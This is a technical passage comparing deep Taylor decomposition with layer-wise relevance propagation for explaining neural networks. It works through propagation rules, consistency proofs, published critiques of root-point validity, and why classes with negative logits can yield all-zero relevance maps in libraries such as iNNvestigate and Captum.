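| z | x_i | any of these domains | (0, 0) | (−1, 4) |
| z⁺ | x_i if w_ij > 0, otherwise 0 | zero or above | (1, 0.5) | (0, 3) |
| z^B | x_i − l_i if w_ij > 0, x_i − h_i if w_ij < 0 | between l_i and h_i | (2, 1) for a box from 0 to 3 | (1, 2) |

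LRP's γ-rule also fits this scheme. Its direction is x_i·(1 + γ) for positive weights and x_i for the others. With γ = 1, the root for h2 is (0.57, 0.29) and the inputs get relevances of −0.43 and 3.43. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) also treats the γ-rule and LRP-0 as choices of root point, but notes that the origin, which LRP-0 uses, is not a valid root in general.

### The assumptions and the three propositions

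The framework requires a score that is never negative. Montavon and colleagues consider a function that is zero when the object is absent and positive when it is present, such as a probability or a number of objects. The z⁺-rule also requires non-negative activations, which ReLUs produce.

The third assumption, that no bias is positive, guarantees that the search finds a root. At the far end of the z⁺ path, all the supporting inputs are zero and only the opposing ones remain, so the total cannot be positive unless the bias is. If h2 had a bias of 4, its total would be 7, and setting x2 to zero would only lower it to 3. For the total to reach zero, x2 would have to be −1.5, which is outside the domain.

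Ordinary training often produces positive biases. The 2017 tutorial recommends forcing biases to be zero or negative during training, and adds that negative biases make activations sparser, which helps keep the relevance of different neurons separate. For networks that are already trained, Montavon and colleagues treat a positive bias as an extra neuron that can receive relevance. They add the bias to the denominator, so the pixels together receive less than the full score.

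Under these assumptions they prove that three of the rules are consistent, meaning both conservative and positive. The propositions concern a network with a single layer of ReLU neurons, whose outputs x_j add up to the score. The first step in explaining this network is to split the sum. Since no x_j can be negative, the sum is zero only when every x_j is zero, so the only possible root is the origin. All the derivatives are 1, and each neuron's relevance equals its activation: R_j = x_j. For the second step, from the neurons to the inputs, the propositions are:

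1. The w²-rule is consistent for all real inputs.
2. The z⁺-rule is consistent for all non-negative inputs.
3. The z^B-rule is consistent for all inputs inside the box.

The proof of the second is short. Write z_ij⁺ for x_i·w_ij⁺. If Σ_i z_ij⁺ is above zero for every neuron j, then

```
Σ_i R_i = Σ_i Σ_j  z_ij⁺ / Σ_i' z_i'j⁺ · R_j
        = Σ_j R_j · ( Σ_i z_ij⁺ / Σ_i' z_i'j⁺ )
        = Σ_j R_j = Σ_j x_j = f(x)
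```

which is conservation. Positivity follows because z_ij⁺ and R_j are never negative. The remaining case is a neuron with Σ_i z_ij⁺ = 0. None of its inputs makes a positive contribution, and its bias is not positive either, so its output is zero and it has no relevance to pass on.

The other two proofs replace z_ij⁺ with a different non-negative quantity. The proof for the w²-rule uses w_ij². The proof for the z^B-rule uses (x_i − l_i)·w_ij⁺ + (x_i − h_i)·w_ij⁻, which is non-negative because the first product multiplies two non-negative numbers and the second multiplies two non-positive ones.

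If every local expansion in a deeper network is consistent, the whole map is too. But consistency is not enough to choose between the three rules, or even to reject the method that assigns all the relevance to the first input, so the case for any particular rule depends on its root points.

### Relevance models for deeper networks

In a deeper network, a hidden neuron's relevance does not generally equal its activation, because it also depends on the layers above. For example, a neuron that detects wheels should matter for "motorcycle" only if higher layers use it for that class. Expanding the neuron's relevance on the layer below requires an explicit function from that layer's activations to the relevance. Montavon and colleagues call such a function a relevance model and propose two.

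The min-max relevance model learns the function. It imitates the relevance R_k with a small network of its own:

```
y_j = max(0, Σ_i x_i·u_ij + a_j)
a_j = min(0, Σ_l R_l·u_lj + d_j)
estimate of R_k = Σ_j y_j
```

The x_i are activations from below, and the R_l are relevances from above. Training fits the parameters u and d by minimising the squared error of the estimate. The term a_j acts as a bias that is never positive, and it can switch off a unit y_j when the relevances above do not match the pattern the unit detects. Since the model has the same form as the one-layer network, the same rules apply. However, conservation holds only as far as the estimate is accurate, and a large network would need a great many of these models.

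The training-free relevance model uses the existing weights. Suppose the layer above has already passed down its relevance with the z⁺-rule. The relevance of neuron k, with activation a_k, is then

```
R_k = Σ_l ( a_k·w_kl⁺ / Σ_k' a_k'·w_k'l⁺ ) · R_l = a_k · c_k
```

where c_k collects everything except a_k. If c_k is positive and constant, R_k behaves exactly like a ReLU neuron whose weights and bias have all been multiplied by c_k. It has the same root points as the original neuron, and c_k cancels from the shares. After another z⁺ step, the relevance of each neuron one layer down again has the form activation times constant, so the argument can repeat. It starts at the output, where the relevance equals the score and the constant is 1.

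c_k is not actually constant, because a_k also appears in the denominator. Montavon and colleagues argue that a_k is only one of many terms there, so changing it has little effect. The example network is too small for this argument to hold. For class A, halving h2 while keeping h1 fixed reduces h2's constant from 5/3 to 4/3.

This also explains why the training-free model requires the z⁺-rule in every layer except the first. The next step down needs relevance of the form a_k·c_k with a positive c_k. The w²- and z^B-rules can give relevance to a neuron with zero activation, so they don't produce this form. The z-rule does, but its c_k may be negative. No further step follows the first layer, so the w²- or z^B-rule can be used there, depending on the kind of input.

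Pooling adds one more factor, the ratio between the pooled value and the plain sum of the values in the pool. The journal version argues that this ratio can also count as constant, since it doesn't change when the values swap places or all grow in the same proportion. The resulting rule shares relevance in proportion to activation, even in max-pooling layers, where LRP's usual rule gives all of it to the largest value. The tutorial argues for proportional sharing because the map then changes smoothly when another neuron becomes the largest.

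For class A, the z⁺-rule in both layers gives:

```
output A:  contributions −1 (h1) and 6 (h2), relevance 5
           R(h1) = 0
           R(h2) = 5

h2:        contributions −1 (x1) and 4 (x2), relevance 5
           to x1: 0
           to x2: 5

R(x1) = 0
R(x2) = 5
```

The last step can use other rules instead. The w²-rule gives the inputs (1, 4), and the z^B-rule with a box from 0 to 3 gives (1.67, 3.33). All three maps are consistent, and none gives x1 the −4 it gets from gradient×input. A positive relevance for x1 doesn't contradict that −4, because the methods compare x1 = 1 with different values. Gradient×input compares it with zero, and a lower x1 would have raised the score. The w²- and z^B-rules compare it with a higher value, which would have lowered the score.

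### Experiments on digits and photographs

Montavon and colleagues first tested the method on a task designed to meet its assumptions. They placed two MNIST digits side by side in a 28×56-pixel image and trained a network to detect whether one of them was a 0, 1, 2 or 3. The target was 100 if such a digit was present and 0 if not, so that every positive image would have about the same amount of relevance to distribute. They kept all biases at zero or below. The output could not be negative because it was a sum of ReLU neurons.

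The first experiment compared the w²- and z^B-rules with two older methods on a network with one layer of 400 ReLU neurons. The first method, sensitivity analysis, uses the squared gradient and corresponds to a Taylor expansion at a point an infinitesimal step away from the input. The score is almost unchanged at that point, so the expansion leaves nearly the whole score unexplained. The second method was a Taylor expansion of the whole network at the nearest point where the score had fallen below a tenth of its original value.

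All four methods put most of the relevance on the correct digit, but the maps had different flaws:

- Sensitivity analysis reacted strongly to some images and weakly to others, and gave relevance to the empty border.
- The nearest-root expansion was selective but missed parts of the digit.
- The w²-rule produced blurred maps that did not line up well with the strokes, as one might expect from a rule that ignores pixel values within each neuron.
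- The z^B-rule also blurred the digits, but it covered them fully and lined up with them.

The experiment measured conservation by plotting the sum of the pixel relevances against the network's output for many images, and positivity by counting how often each relevance value occurred. The nearest-root maps were mostly positive, but their sums fell well short of the network's output. Both deep Taylor rules satisfied both properties completely. The propositions already guarantee this for the network tested, so the result is mainly a check on the software.

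The second network was a better test because it needed a relevance model. Its first layer had 400 ReLU neurons, summed in groups of four, and its second layer had another 400, summed into the output. Montavon and colleagues used the z⁺-rule at the top and the z^B-rule at the pixels. The training-free maps conserved relevance fully, and the min-max maps nearly did. The older methods gave noisier maps than they had for the shallow network, with some relevance on the distracting digit, while the deep Taylor maps stayed much the same.

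The two relevance models produced maps of similar quality, and the journal version takes this as a sign that the training-free approximations hold in practice. This is fairly weak support, because both models used the same rules in the same layers, so similar maps are unsurprising, and the maps were compared by eye.

They then applied the training-free version to two networks from the ImageNet competition, CaffeNet and GoogleNet, without retraining them. They treated the networks' positive biases as extra neurons and skipped the normalisation layers. The test images came from Pixabay and Wikimedia Commons. The maps highlighted a shark's dorsal fin, a cat's head, the flame above some matchsticks and both of the frogs in one picture. Sensitivity analysis highlighted one frog more than the other and missed part of the shark's outline. The map was more diffuse for a picture of overlapping sheep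 against a background of the same colour.

GoogleNet was more accurate than CaffeNet and gave sharper maps. A close-up of a volcano showed relevance on both sides of its outline, which makes sense because detecting an edge requires both sides. The close-up also showed the spacing of the filters in each network's first layer, which was four pixels in CaffeNet and two in GoogleNet.

These photographs are illustrations, and the paper refers readers elsewhere for a quantitative comparison. Each one shows an object of the class being explained, so they reveal little about maps for classes the network rejects.

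## How the two frameworks differ, and whether the Taylor argument holds

The two frameworks make different assumptions about the network and allow different values in a map. For class A of the example network, LRP-0 returns (−4, 9), while deep Taylor decomposition with the z⁺-rule returns (0, 5).

| | LRP | Deep Taylor decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the rules | Conservation and a few other constraints, then trial and error | Taylor expansion of each neuron's relevance at a root point |
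| Negative relevance | Allowed, as evidence against the class | Ruled out by the w²-, z⁺- and z^B-rules |
| Explained score | Positive or negative | Zero or above |
| Inputs | Any real numbers, except under the γ-rule | Any, but the range of the inputs determines the rule |
| Biases | Any, though they can absorb relevance | Zero or below; positive ones count as extra neurons |
| Choices left to the user | A rule for each layer, and values for α, β, γ or ε | A rule for the first layer; the z⁺-rule everywhere else |

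The last row matters most in daily use. *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025) calls α, β, γ and ε free "interpretability-hyperparameters" that the user must set or optimise. Montavon and colleagues present deep Taylor decomposition as needing no such tuning. The user has no numerical parameters to set, but the choice of root points involves just as much freedom, and Montavon and colleagues made that choice for the user.

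### Where the rules coincide

The z⁺-rule and the αβ-rule with α = 1, β = 0 are the same when a layer's inputs are zero or above. The z⁺-rule multiplies each input by the positive part of its weight, while the αβ-rule multiplies the input by its weight and then takes the positive part of the product, which gives the same result unless the input is negative.

The αβ-rule and the z⁺-rule differ when an input is negative. An input of −1 with a weight of −2 contributes +2, so the αβ-rule gives it a share of the relevance and the z⁺-rule gives it nothing. If the weight is +2, the contribution is −2. The αβ-rule then gives the input no share, but the z⁺ formula puts −2 in the numerator, so it no longer guarantees positive relevance.

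The two rules treat biases the same way. The version of the αβ-rule in the DTD paper's supplement adds any positive bias to the denominator of the positive part. Deep Taylor decomposition does the same when it treats a positive bias as an extra neuron.

The γ-rule approaches this shared rule as γ grows. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) writes the γ-rule in terms of positive contributions instead of positive weights. In that form, its limit is the αβ-rule with α = 1, β = 0 for inputs of either sign.

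The other overlaps are partial. The z-rule equals LRP-0 in a network without biases, but the three consistency propositions don't cover it. Like LRP-ε, the z^B-rule has extra terms in its denominator, but these keep the relevances from going negative, whereas ε only prevents division by a number close to zero.

### How DTD became the theory of LRP

Montavon and colleagues aimed to reconcile two ways of explaining a network, one that expands it as a mathematical function and one that passes messages through it by a fixed rule. Their 2017 tutorial claims only that LRP corresponds "in some cases" to a deep Taylor decomposition.

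Later descriptions often omit the qualification. *GAMER-MRIL identifies Disability-Related Brain Changes in Multiple Sclerosis* (2023), which applies LRP to brain images, describes LRP as "based on" deep Taylor decomposition. It then uses different rules for different layers, although the training-free argument covers only the z⁺-rule above the first layer. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* quotes an overview by Holzinger and colleagues that lists LRP's "theoretical underpinning" among the reasons to trust it.

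The general deep Taylor formula can reproduce nearly any rule. Suppose a rule gives input i a share s_i of a neuron's relevance, and the shares add up to 1. Setting the search direction to v_i = s_i / w_ij yields exactly those shares, as long as the rule gives no relevance to inputs with zero weight.

The αβ-rule with α = 2, β = 1 therefore has root points too. For h2, which has an output of 3, it gives x1 a share of −1 and x2 a share of 2. The corresponding root is (−2, −1), where its weighted sum is 2 − 2 = 0. The rule fits the algebra of deep Taylor decomposition but violates the conditions meant to justify it, because non-negative inputs can't reach this root and x1 receives negative relevance.

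### The supplement's comparison

The supplement to the DTD paper compares the two families of rules on CaffeNet, GoogleNet and the two digit detectors. Montavon and colleagues applied each LRP rule uniformly to all layers and judged the maps by eye.

The deep Taylor maps looked similar in every setting. LRP also produced good maps, but the best parameters differed between networks. The setting α = 2, β = 1 worked well for CaffeNet, gave maps that were too sparse for GoogleNet, and produced a lot of negative relevance on the digits. Some settings left relevance on the irrelevant digit or put negative relevance on the black background.

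LRP did better in other respects. Its maps were sharper, showed less of the grid pattern that comes from filter spacing, and assigned very little relevance to irrelevant parts of the image. The supplement leaves the explanation to future work.

Two of the complaints about LRP are debatable. The digit images coded black as −0.5, so a black pixel did contribute to the neurons above it, and its negative relevance is not obviously an artefact. Steadiness across networks may mean that the method reliably finds the object, or that its maps depend very little on the network. The second possibility became more worrying when Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) found, in *When Explanations Lie*, that deep Taylor maps, like those of several other methods, did not depend on the parameters of later layers.

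### A valid root must lie in the same linear region

Sixt and Landgraf looked for the cause of this behaviour in the Taylor argument. They start from the condition that the input and the root point must lie in the same linear region of the network. A ReLU network divides its input space into such regions, and the gradient is constant within each, so a first-order Taylor expansion is exact if both points are in the same region. If they aren't, the gradient at the root may be very different from the gradient at the input, and the error has no general bound.

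Sometimes the linear region containing the input has no root. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 2) equals 2x − 2 for x > 2, so it never falls below 2 in the region containing x = 3.

A single neuron meets the condition, because its root lies on the edge of its own active region. But in a deeper network, the method expands the neuron's relevance, which also depends on the layers above. The first proposition states that the valid region for a root is never larger than the linear region of the part of the network between the root's layer and the explained output.

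The proof works down from the output, where the relevance is the score, so a root has to lie in the score's linear region. One layer down, the expansion has to be valid for both the relevance computed so far and the layer in between, so the region can shrink but not grow. Expanding neuron by neuron was meant to avoid the difficulties of expanding the whole network, but the linear regions are still small, and in the worst case their number grows exponentially with depth.

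The example network shows the problem directly. Put a ReLU on class A's output, so that the score is never negative. The z⁺-rule passes the whole score to h2, which means that h2's relevance, as a function of the inputs near (1, 2), is the score itself. The training-free model replaces it with h2's activation times a constant of 5/3:

```
exact relevance of h2:   max(0, −4·x1 + 4.5·x2)
training-free model:     5/3 · h2 = max(0, −1.67·x1 + 3.33·x2)
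```

The exact relevance and the relevance model both equal 5 at the actual input. If x1 stays at 1 and x2 falls, the exact relevance reaches zero at x2 = 0.89, but the relevance model reaches zero only at x2 = 0.5, which the z⁺-rule uses as its root. There, class A's logit is −1.75, so the output ReLU is inactive and the gradient of the score is zero. The root is therefore valid for the relevance model but not for the network. The w²-rule, the z^B-rule and the γ-rule with γ = 1 have the same problem, since class A's logit at their roots for h2 is −2.8, −3.5 and −1, respectively.

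Sixt and Landgraf object that the model's constant cannot be the same for every input, because a different input can produce a completely different output. It could be constant near the input if the root stayed in the same linear region as the input, but the method does not ensure that it does.

They also dispute that keeping biases at zero or below makes the origin a valid root. With a bias of −1 on every neuron, the score at the origin is zero, but so is the gradient, so the origin lies in a different region from any input with a positive score. This objection is sound against expanding a whole network at the origin, but weaker against the neuron-by-neuron rules, which stop as soon as the neuron's total reaches zero and use the slope from the active side.

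### Fixed roots lead back to the gradient

If the root points satisfy this condition and don't move when the input changes slightly, deep Taylor decomposition reduces to a form of gradient×input, as Sixt and Landgraf prove in their second proposition.

Class A shows why. Expand the logit at a fixed hidden root (g1, g2), then expand both hidden relevances at a fixed input root (r1, r2):

```
R(h1) = −1·(h1 − g1)
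R(h2) =  2·(h2 − g2)

R(x1) = (−1·2 + 2·(−1))    · (x1 − r1) = −4·(x1 − r1)
R(x2) = (−1·(−0.5) + 2·2)  · (x2 − r2) = 4.5·(x2 − r2)
```

The hidden root enters the hidden relevances only as a constant, so it disappears when we differentiate them. This leaves the gradient of class A, (−4, 4.5), multiplied by the distance from the input root. If that root is the origin, the result is gradient×input.

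The same thing happens at any depth because, by the chain rule, the slopes of successive layers multiply to give the ordinary gradient. Any relevance left at the root appears as a separate term.

Using one fixed root for each linear region would be reasonable and efficient, because the user would need to search for a root only once per region. But the maps would then contain the gradient's noise, which deep Taylor decomposition was designed to avoid. The proposition doesn't apply to the z⁺-rule as people use it, because the rule's roots change with the input.

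### Moving roots can justify almost any map

If roots move with the input, a different problem arises. Take h2's relevance in the expansion above, 2·(h2 − g2), and let the root g2 depend on h2:

| Choice of g2 | Relevance of h2 | Slope passed to the layer below |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 2·(h2 − g2) | 2 |
| Always half of h2 | h2 | 1 |
| Always twice h2 | −2·h2 | −2 |

Increasing h2 raises its relevance in the first two cases and lowers it in the third. All three cases use the same weights and input. With h1 unchanged, the last two roots both lie where class A's score is positive.

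The third proposition gives the general formula for the slope of a neuron's relevance, which is the network's own slope minus a term for how quickly the root moves. Deep Taylor decomposition does not limit that second term. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that someone could justify any explanation by choosing suitable roots, and that a theory with this much freedom is insufficient.

Even a single Taylor expansion of the whole network can give opposite maps, depending on the root point. Lowering x2 until class A's score reaches zero gives the map (0, 5), while raising x1 to 2.25 instead gives (5, 0). Both expansions are exact, and both maps are conservative and positive, but each assigns all the relevance to a different input.

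The DTD paper never claims that its principles single out one map. Montavon and colleagues write that it is impossible in practice to list every property a meaningful map should have, and that the choice of algorithm has to supply the rest. They prefer roots close to the input, but this only slightly favours one map over the other, because the two roots are 1.11 and 1.25 away. Requiring the nearest root would decide between the maps, but the z⁺-rule doesn't choose the nearest root either.

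Sixt and Landgraf contrast this with Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a payoff among the players who earned it. Four axioms determine Shapley values uniquely, but deep Taylor decomposition has no comparable result.

### Smooth activations bring in higher derivatives

Linear regions are specific to ReLUs and similar functions, so one might try to avoid them with a smooth activation function such as softplus. Softplus has no kinks, and its Taylor expansion can start from any point.

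Repeated Taylor expansion is difficult for a smooth function because its slope changes from point to point. The relevance of the top hidden layer contains the slope of the output, so expanding it one layer further down requires a second derivative. Each further layer raises the order by one, so a network with n layers involves derivatives of order n. In a ReLU network, all these higher-order terms are zero within a linear region.

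Sixt and Landgraf prove in their fourth proposition that such terms appear, and remark that the behavior of long chains of them is unknown. A first-order expansion of a smooth function also leaves a remainder, and making it small could take an unreasonable number of higher-order terms.

### Testing the roots on 1,000 inputs

Sixt and Landgraf then checked whether the usual rules choose valid roots. They built a network of three linear layers, each followed by a ReLU, with 10 inputs and 10 neurons per layer. The weights were random and the biases were zero or below, as the DTD paper recommends. They drew 1,000 random inputs for which the network's output was above 0.1 and calculated the root points explicitly. To check their code, they compared its results with those from Captum, a software library for explaining neural networks, and the two differed by less than one part in a hundred million.

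One test compared the network's gradient at each root with its gradient at the original input. Points in the same linear region must have equal gradients, but points in different regions can too, so the test can overcount valid roots but not undercount them. With the γ-rule at γ = 1, 38.70% of the roots passed. LRP-0, the w²-rule and the z⁺-rule also fell short of the 100% that the theory requires.

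They also compared the network's output at each root with its output at the input. With γ = 1, the two outputs were identical in 13.85% of cases, so moving to these roots removed nothing the network had responded to. Some of these cases may be trivial, because the published pseudocode gives a neuron with no relevance the input itself as its root, which would pass the gradient test and leave the output unchanged.

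The network was tiny and untrained, but the theory requires every root to be valid, so one network with invalid roots is enough to refute the claim that the rules guarantee valid roots. According to the paper, larger networks should do worse because they have more linear regions.

The test doesn't measure how wrong the resulting maps are. A root fails even if the gradient changes only because one unimportant neuron has switched off, which in a large network might make very little difference to the relevances. Measuring the gap between the approximate and exact relevance in trained networks would be more informative than counting failures.

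### The rules as approximations

One could defend the rules as approximations that users should judge by their results. Montavon and colleagues partly take this position, since they present the constants in the training-free model as approximations. On this reading, deep Taylor decomposition is exact for one layer of ReLU neurons and a way to find plausible rules for deeper networks.

Some properties of the rules do not depend on Taylor's theorem. The proof that the z⁺-rule conserves relevance and never makes it negative uses only the formula for the shares, so it holds even if every root is invalid, as long as the score is not negative and no bias is positive.

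These properties are too weak to make a map correct, however. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that some LRP rules can give relevance to an input that has no effect on the output. Here is a small case that meets all the assumptions of deep Taylor decomposition:

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1)
score = h1 − h2
```

A network with hidden neurons h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1) and score h1 − h2 computes x2 for non-negative inputs, because x1 cancels out. With x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, the hidden neurons are 3 and 1 and the score is 2. The z⁺-rule leaves out the negative contribution of h2, so it assigns the whole score to h1 and splits it into 0.67 for x1 and 1.33 for x2. LRP-0 gives (0, 2). If a single neuron, ReLU(x2), computed the same score, the z⁺-rule would also give (0, 2). Two networks that give the same score for every non-negative input can therefore have different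 z⁺ maps.

Many users already judge rules by their results. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) recommends rules by field. LRP-ε has worked well on language, while the αβ-rule and the γ-rule have suited image networks better, especially in convolutional layers. The paper lists the lack of a free parameter as an advantage of α = 1, β = 0, without referring to root points.

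A recent experiment suggests that support from the Taylor argument is a poor guide to performance. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) compares LRP rules on networks that process graphs, using synthetic data in which the relevant nodes are known. When the signal formed a clear structure, such as a hub or a pathway, the networks classified the data perfectly, so the quality of the maps depended on the rule:

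| | LRP-ε and γ-rule | αβ-rule and z⁺-rule |
|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked node is a relevant one | 100% | about 60–64% |
| Share of relevance on relevant nodes | about 93–98% | about 55–67% |

The z⁺-rule, the preferred rule in deep Taylor decomposition, was in the weaker group. All the rules performed poorly when the signal was a sparse "needle", a task on which the networks themselves were only about 80% accurate. These are artificial tasks on one type of network, and the ranking may well reverse on photographs, but they at least have a known answer to compare the maps with.

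The defence is harder to sustain on most real tasks. Sixt and Landgraf point out that people want explanations because they don't understand the model, so they can't easily tell a bad explanation from a surprising model. A map can also highlight the right object for the wrong reason. In their visual question-answering experiment, z⁺ maps highlighted the correct object but barely changed when computed for a wrong answer instead.

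They see no way to repair the theory and suggest methods with a simpler motivation, such as finding which information one can delete without changing the output. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* gives LRP a more modest basis, deriving it from the chain rule with modified local derivatives. This derivation accurately describes what the rules compute and requires no root points, but it doesn't explain why one modification should be better than another.

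## Why a class with a negative logit can get an all-zero map

The deep Taylor rules produce conservative and positive maps even when their root points are invalid, but only for scores of zero or above. Class B of the example network has a logit of −1, and no map can be both conservative and positive for a negative score, so an implementation has to violate at least one of these properties. If it replaces the logit with zero, the whole map becomes zero.

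### From a score of zero to an empty map

Montavon and colleagues point out that if the score is zero, a consistent map must be zero everywhere, because relevances that are never negative can add up to zero only if each of them is zero. They consider this the right result because, when there is no object to detect, every pixel should have zero relevance, rather than positive and negative relevances that cancel out.

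Let the example network have a third class, C, with the logit 3·h1 − h2, which is 3 − 3 = 0. Its gradient×input map is (7, −7), so the first input strongly supports the class and the second opposes it equally. The only consistent map is (0, 0). An empty image and an image with strong but balanced evidence would therefore get the same map.

For class B, the two properties contradict each other:

```
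conservation:  R(x1) + R(x2) = −1
positivity:    R(x1) ≥ 0 and R(x2) ≥ 0, so R(x1) + R(x2) ≥ 0
```

An implementation that accepts a negative logit anyway has three options:

- It can clamp the logit, which means explaining max(0, −1) = 0 instead of −1.
- It can allow negative relevance and distribute the −1.
- It can keep positivity and drop conservation, for example by using a starting relevance of 1. The z⁺-rule then returns (1, 0).

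Clamping also breaks conservation relative to the original logit, because the relevances (0, 0) sum to 0 rather than −1. Conservation holds only for the clamped score, which is 0.

Clamping a negative logit to zero makes the whole map zero because every rule multiplies by the relevance from the layer above. Julia-XAI's *Developer Documentation*, which covers a set of explanation packages for the Julia language, gives a single formula for LRP-0, LRP-ε and the γ-rule. Each term in it is a fraction multiplied by the relevance of a neuron in the layer above. The αβ-rule and the deep Taylor rules have the same form. If the starting relevance is zero, the relevance at every layer down to the inputs is therefore also zero, whatever the weights and the image.

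The Taylor argument also gives an all-zero map. A clamped output behaves like a ReLU neuron with a negative total, so the score is zero at the input x. The input is therefore its own root point x̃, and the difference x − x̃, which multiplies every derivative in the expansion, is zero for every pixel.

A clamped map therefore doesn't show how negative the logit was, since logits of −0.01 and −50 give the same empty map. The change at zero can also look more abrupt than it is. If someone lowers only the output bias of a class, then as the logit approaches zero, the z⁺-rule shrinks all the input relevances by the same factor. Software that rescales each map to its own maximum hides this, so the heatmap keeps its full colour at a logit of 0.01 and vanishes at −0.01.

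### A blank map in practice

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, encountered this with an image classifier. Each image contained outlines of circles and squares, called frames. The network had to decide which shape covered more pixels, and it was right more than 99% of the time. In one test image, a circular frame covered 342 pixels and two square frames covered 255. The network correctly chose circles, and the researchers then asked for an explanation of the rejected class, squares.

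Compared with a blank image, the pixels of the square frames should raise the score for squares and those of the circular frame should lower it. Gradient×input distinguished the square frames from the circular one, although its map was somewhat noisy. The αβ-rule with α = 1, β = 0 gave negative relevance to all three frames, and deep Taylor decomposition produced an all-zero map.

The last two results are surprising because the αβ-rule with α = 1, β = 0 and deep Taylor decomposition are equivalent for ReLU networks and gave identical maps for the winning class. The difference must come from how they treat the negative score at the output. Mamalakis and colleagues say the deep Taylor map is blank because the method is valid only for positive outputs. They say the αβ-rule's map is all negative because the rule's fractions can't be negative when α = 1 and β = 0. The relevance of every neuron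 therefore has the same sign as the relevance of the neurons above it, and the sign of the logit reaches every pixel.

Anyone who follows the advice to explain rejected classes as a routine check can expect blank maps from deep Taylor decomposition, because rejected classes are the most likely to have negative logits.

### Class B under each rule

For class B, h1 contributes 2 and h2 contributes −3. Without clamping, the backward pass starts at −1 and the result depends on the rule. Under LRP-0, it goes as follows:

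```
output B:  contributions 2 (h1) and −3 (h2), total −1, relevance −1
           R(h1) =  2/(−1) · (−1) =  2
           R(h2) = −3/(−1) · (−1) = −3

h1:        to x1:   2/1 · 2    =  4      to x2:  −1/1 · 2    = −2
h2:        to x1:  −1/3 · (−3) =  1      to x2:   4/3 · (−3) = −4

R(x1) = 5                                R(x2) = −6
```

This is the gradient×input map again, and it has the right signs: x1 raised B's score and x2 lowered it.

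The z⁺-rule assigns no relevance to h2 because its contribution is negative. It gives the whole −1 to h1, which passes it to x1, so the map is (−1, 0). x1 gets negative relevance even though it supported the class, and x2, which opposed the class, gets none. Changing the rule in the first layer doesn't help. The w²-rule turns (−1, 0) into (−0.94, −0.06), a map with no positive values, much like the one for the square frames.

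The αβ-rule with α = 2, β = 1 reverses the signs of both contributions to the output, so h1 receives −2 although it contributed 2, and h2 receives 1 although it contributed −3. The inputs then receive (−5, 4). This map looks normal and sums to the logit, so it is more likely to mislead a reader than an all-zero map.

| Treatment of class B | Hidden relevances | Input relevances | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
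| Clamped, any rule | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| z⁺-rule | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| LRP-0 | (2, −3) | (5, −6) | −1 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 1 | (1, −1.5) | (1.38, −2) | −0.63 |
| αβ-rule, α = 2, β = 1 | (−2, 1) | (−5, 4) | −1 |
| γ-rule, γ = 0.25 | (5, −6) | (9.83, −10.83) | −1 |
| γ-rule, γ = 0.5 | division by zero | none | none |
| γ-rule, γ = 1 | (−4, 3) | (−5.76, 4.76) | −1 |

The reversals happen because negative relevance means something different at the output than at a hidden neuron. A hidden neuron's activation is never negative, so negative relevance there means that the neuron works against the class, and inputs that excite it should also get negative relevance.

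The explained output is the class score itself, so its relevance is negative only because its value is negative, not because it is evidence against the class. LRP-0 divides by this negative value, so the two minus signs cancel. The z⁺- and αβ-rules divide by sums each containing contributions of only one sign. The resulting fractions can't cancel the logit's minus sign, so evidence for the class appears as evidence against it.

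The Taylor argument doesn't cover the unclamped z⁺-rule either, because the relevance model of Montavon and colleagues needs a positive constant, and starting from −1 gives h1 a constant of −1.

The γ-rule can produce either set of signs. It multiplies the positive contribution of h1 by 1 + γ, so the denominator at the output is 2·(1 + γ) − 3, or 2γ − 1. The signs are right when γ is below 0.5, because the denominator is then negative like the logit, and they reverse when γ is above 0.5. Close to 0.5 the relevances become very large. The hidden neurons get (149, −150) at γ = 0.49 and (−151, 150) at γ = 0.51. As γ grows further, their relevances approach the z⁺ result of (−1, 0).

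The critical value of γ depends on the image. If the positive contributions to a negative logit add up to P and the negative ones to −N, with no bias, the denominator is zero at γ = N/P − 1, so a fixed γ can give correct signs for one image and reversed signs for another. Active hidden neurons don't have this problem when the denominator includes the bias, because their totals are positive. The choice of rule therefore needs particular care at the output, where several remedies start.

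### What the software does

iNNvestigate, a library for explaining networks built with the Keras framework, includes deep Taylor decomposition as a ready-made method. By default it explains the output with the highest activation, but users can choose another output by its index. The highest logit is often positive, so users may not encounter blank maps until they ask about another class.

The library's documentation describes a version of deep Taylor decomposition for ReLU networks with bounded inputs and warns that this version doesn't support batch normalisation. It doesn't describe how the method handles negative outputs. Adding a ReLU to the output would produce an all-zero map for every negative logit, but an all-zero map alone doesn't prove that the library adds a ReLU.

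Two issues on iNNvestigate's GitHub page show why the cause needs checking. Issue 319 (August 2023) is titled "Custom keras layer no relevances", which suggests a problem with a custom layer rather than with the logit. Issue 326 (January 2024) reports negative relevance under α = 1, β = 0 for a ResNet, a type of deep image network. A negative logit would cause this even if the software worked correctly, but a layer that the software handles badly might also cause it.

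Captum's source code shows that its LRP function starts the backward pass from 1, then multiplies the resulting relevances by the output score without clamping it. By default, the function uses LRP-ε for linear, convolutional and pooling layers. For class B, the backward pass gives roughly (−5, 6), and multiplying by the class's score of −1 gives (5, −6).

However, the description at the top of the function contradicts the code. According to the description, the relevances add up to 1, and users must multiply them by the score to compare them with other implementations. The code already multiplies by the score, so anyone who follows this advice does it twice and gets (−5, 6) for class B, with both signs reversed. For a positive logit, the same mistake changes only the size of the relevances, so it is easy to miss.

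Captum doesn't clamp negative logits to zero, but it would still return an all-zero map for class B if the model itself ended in a ReLU. The output would be 0, so the final multiplication would set every relevance to zero.

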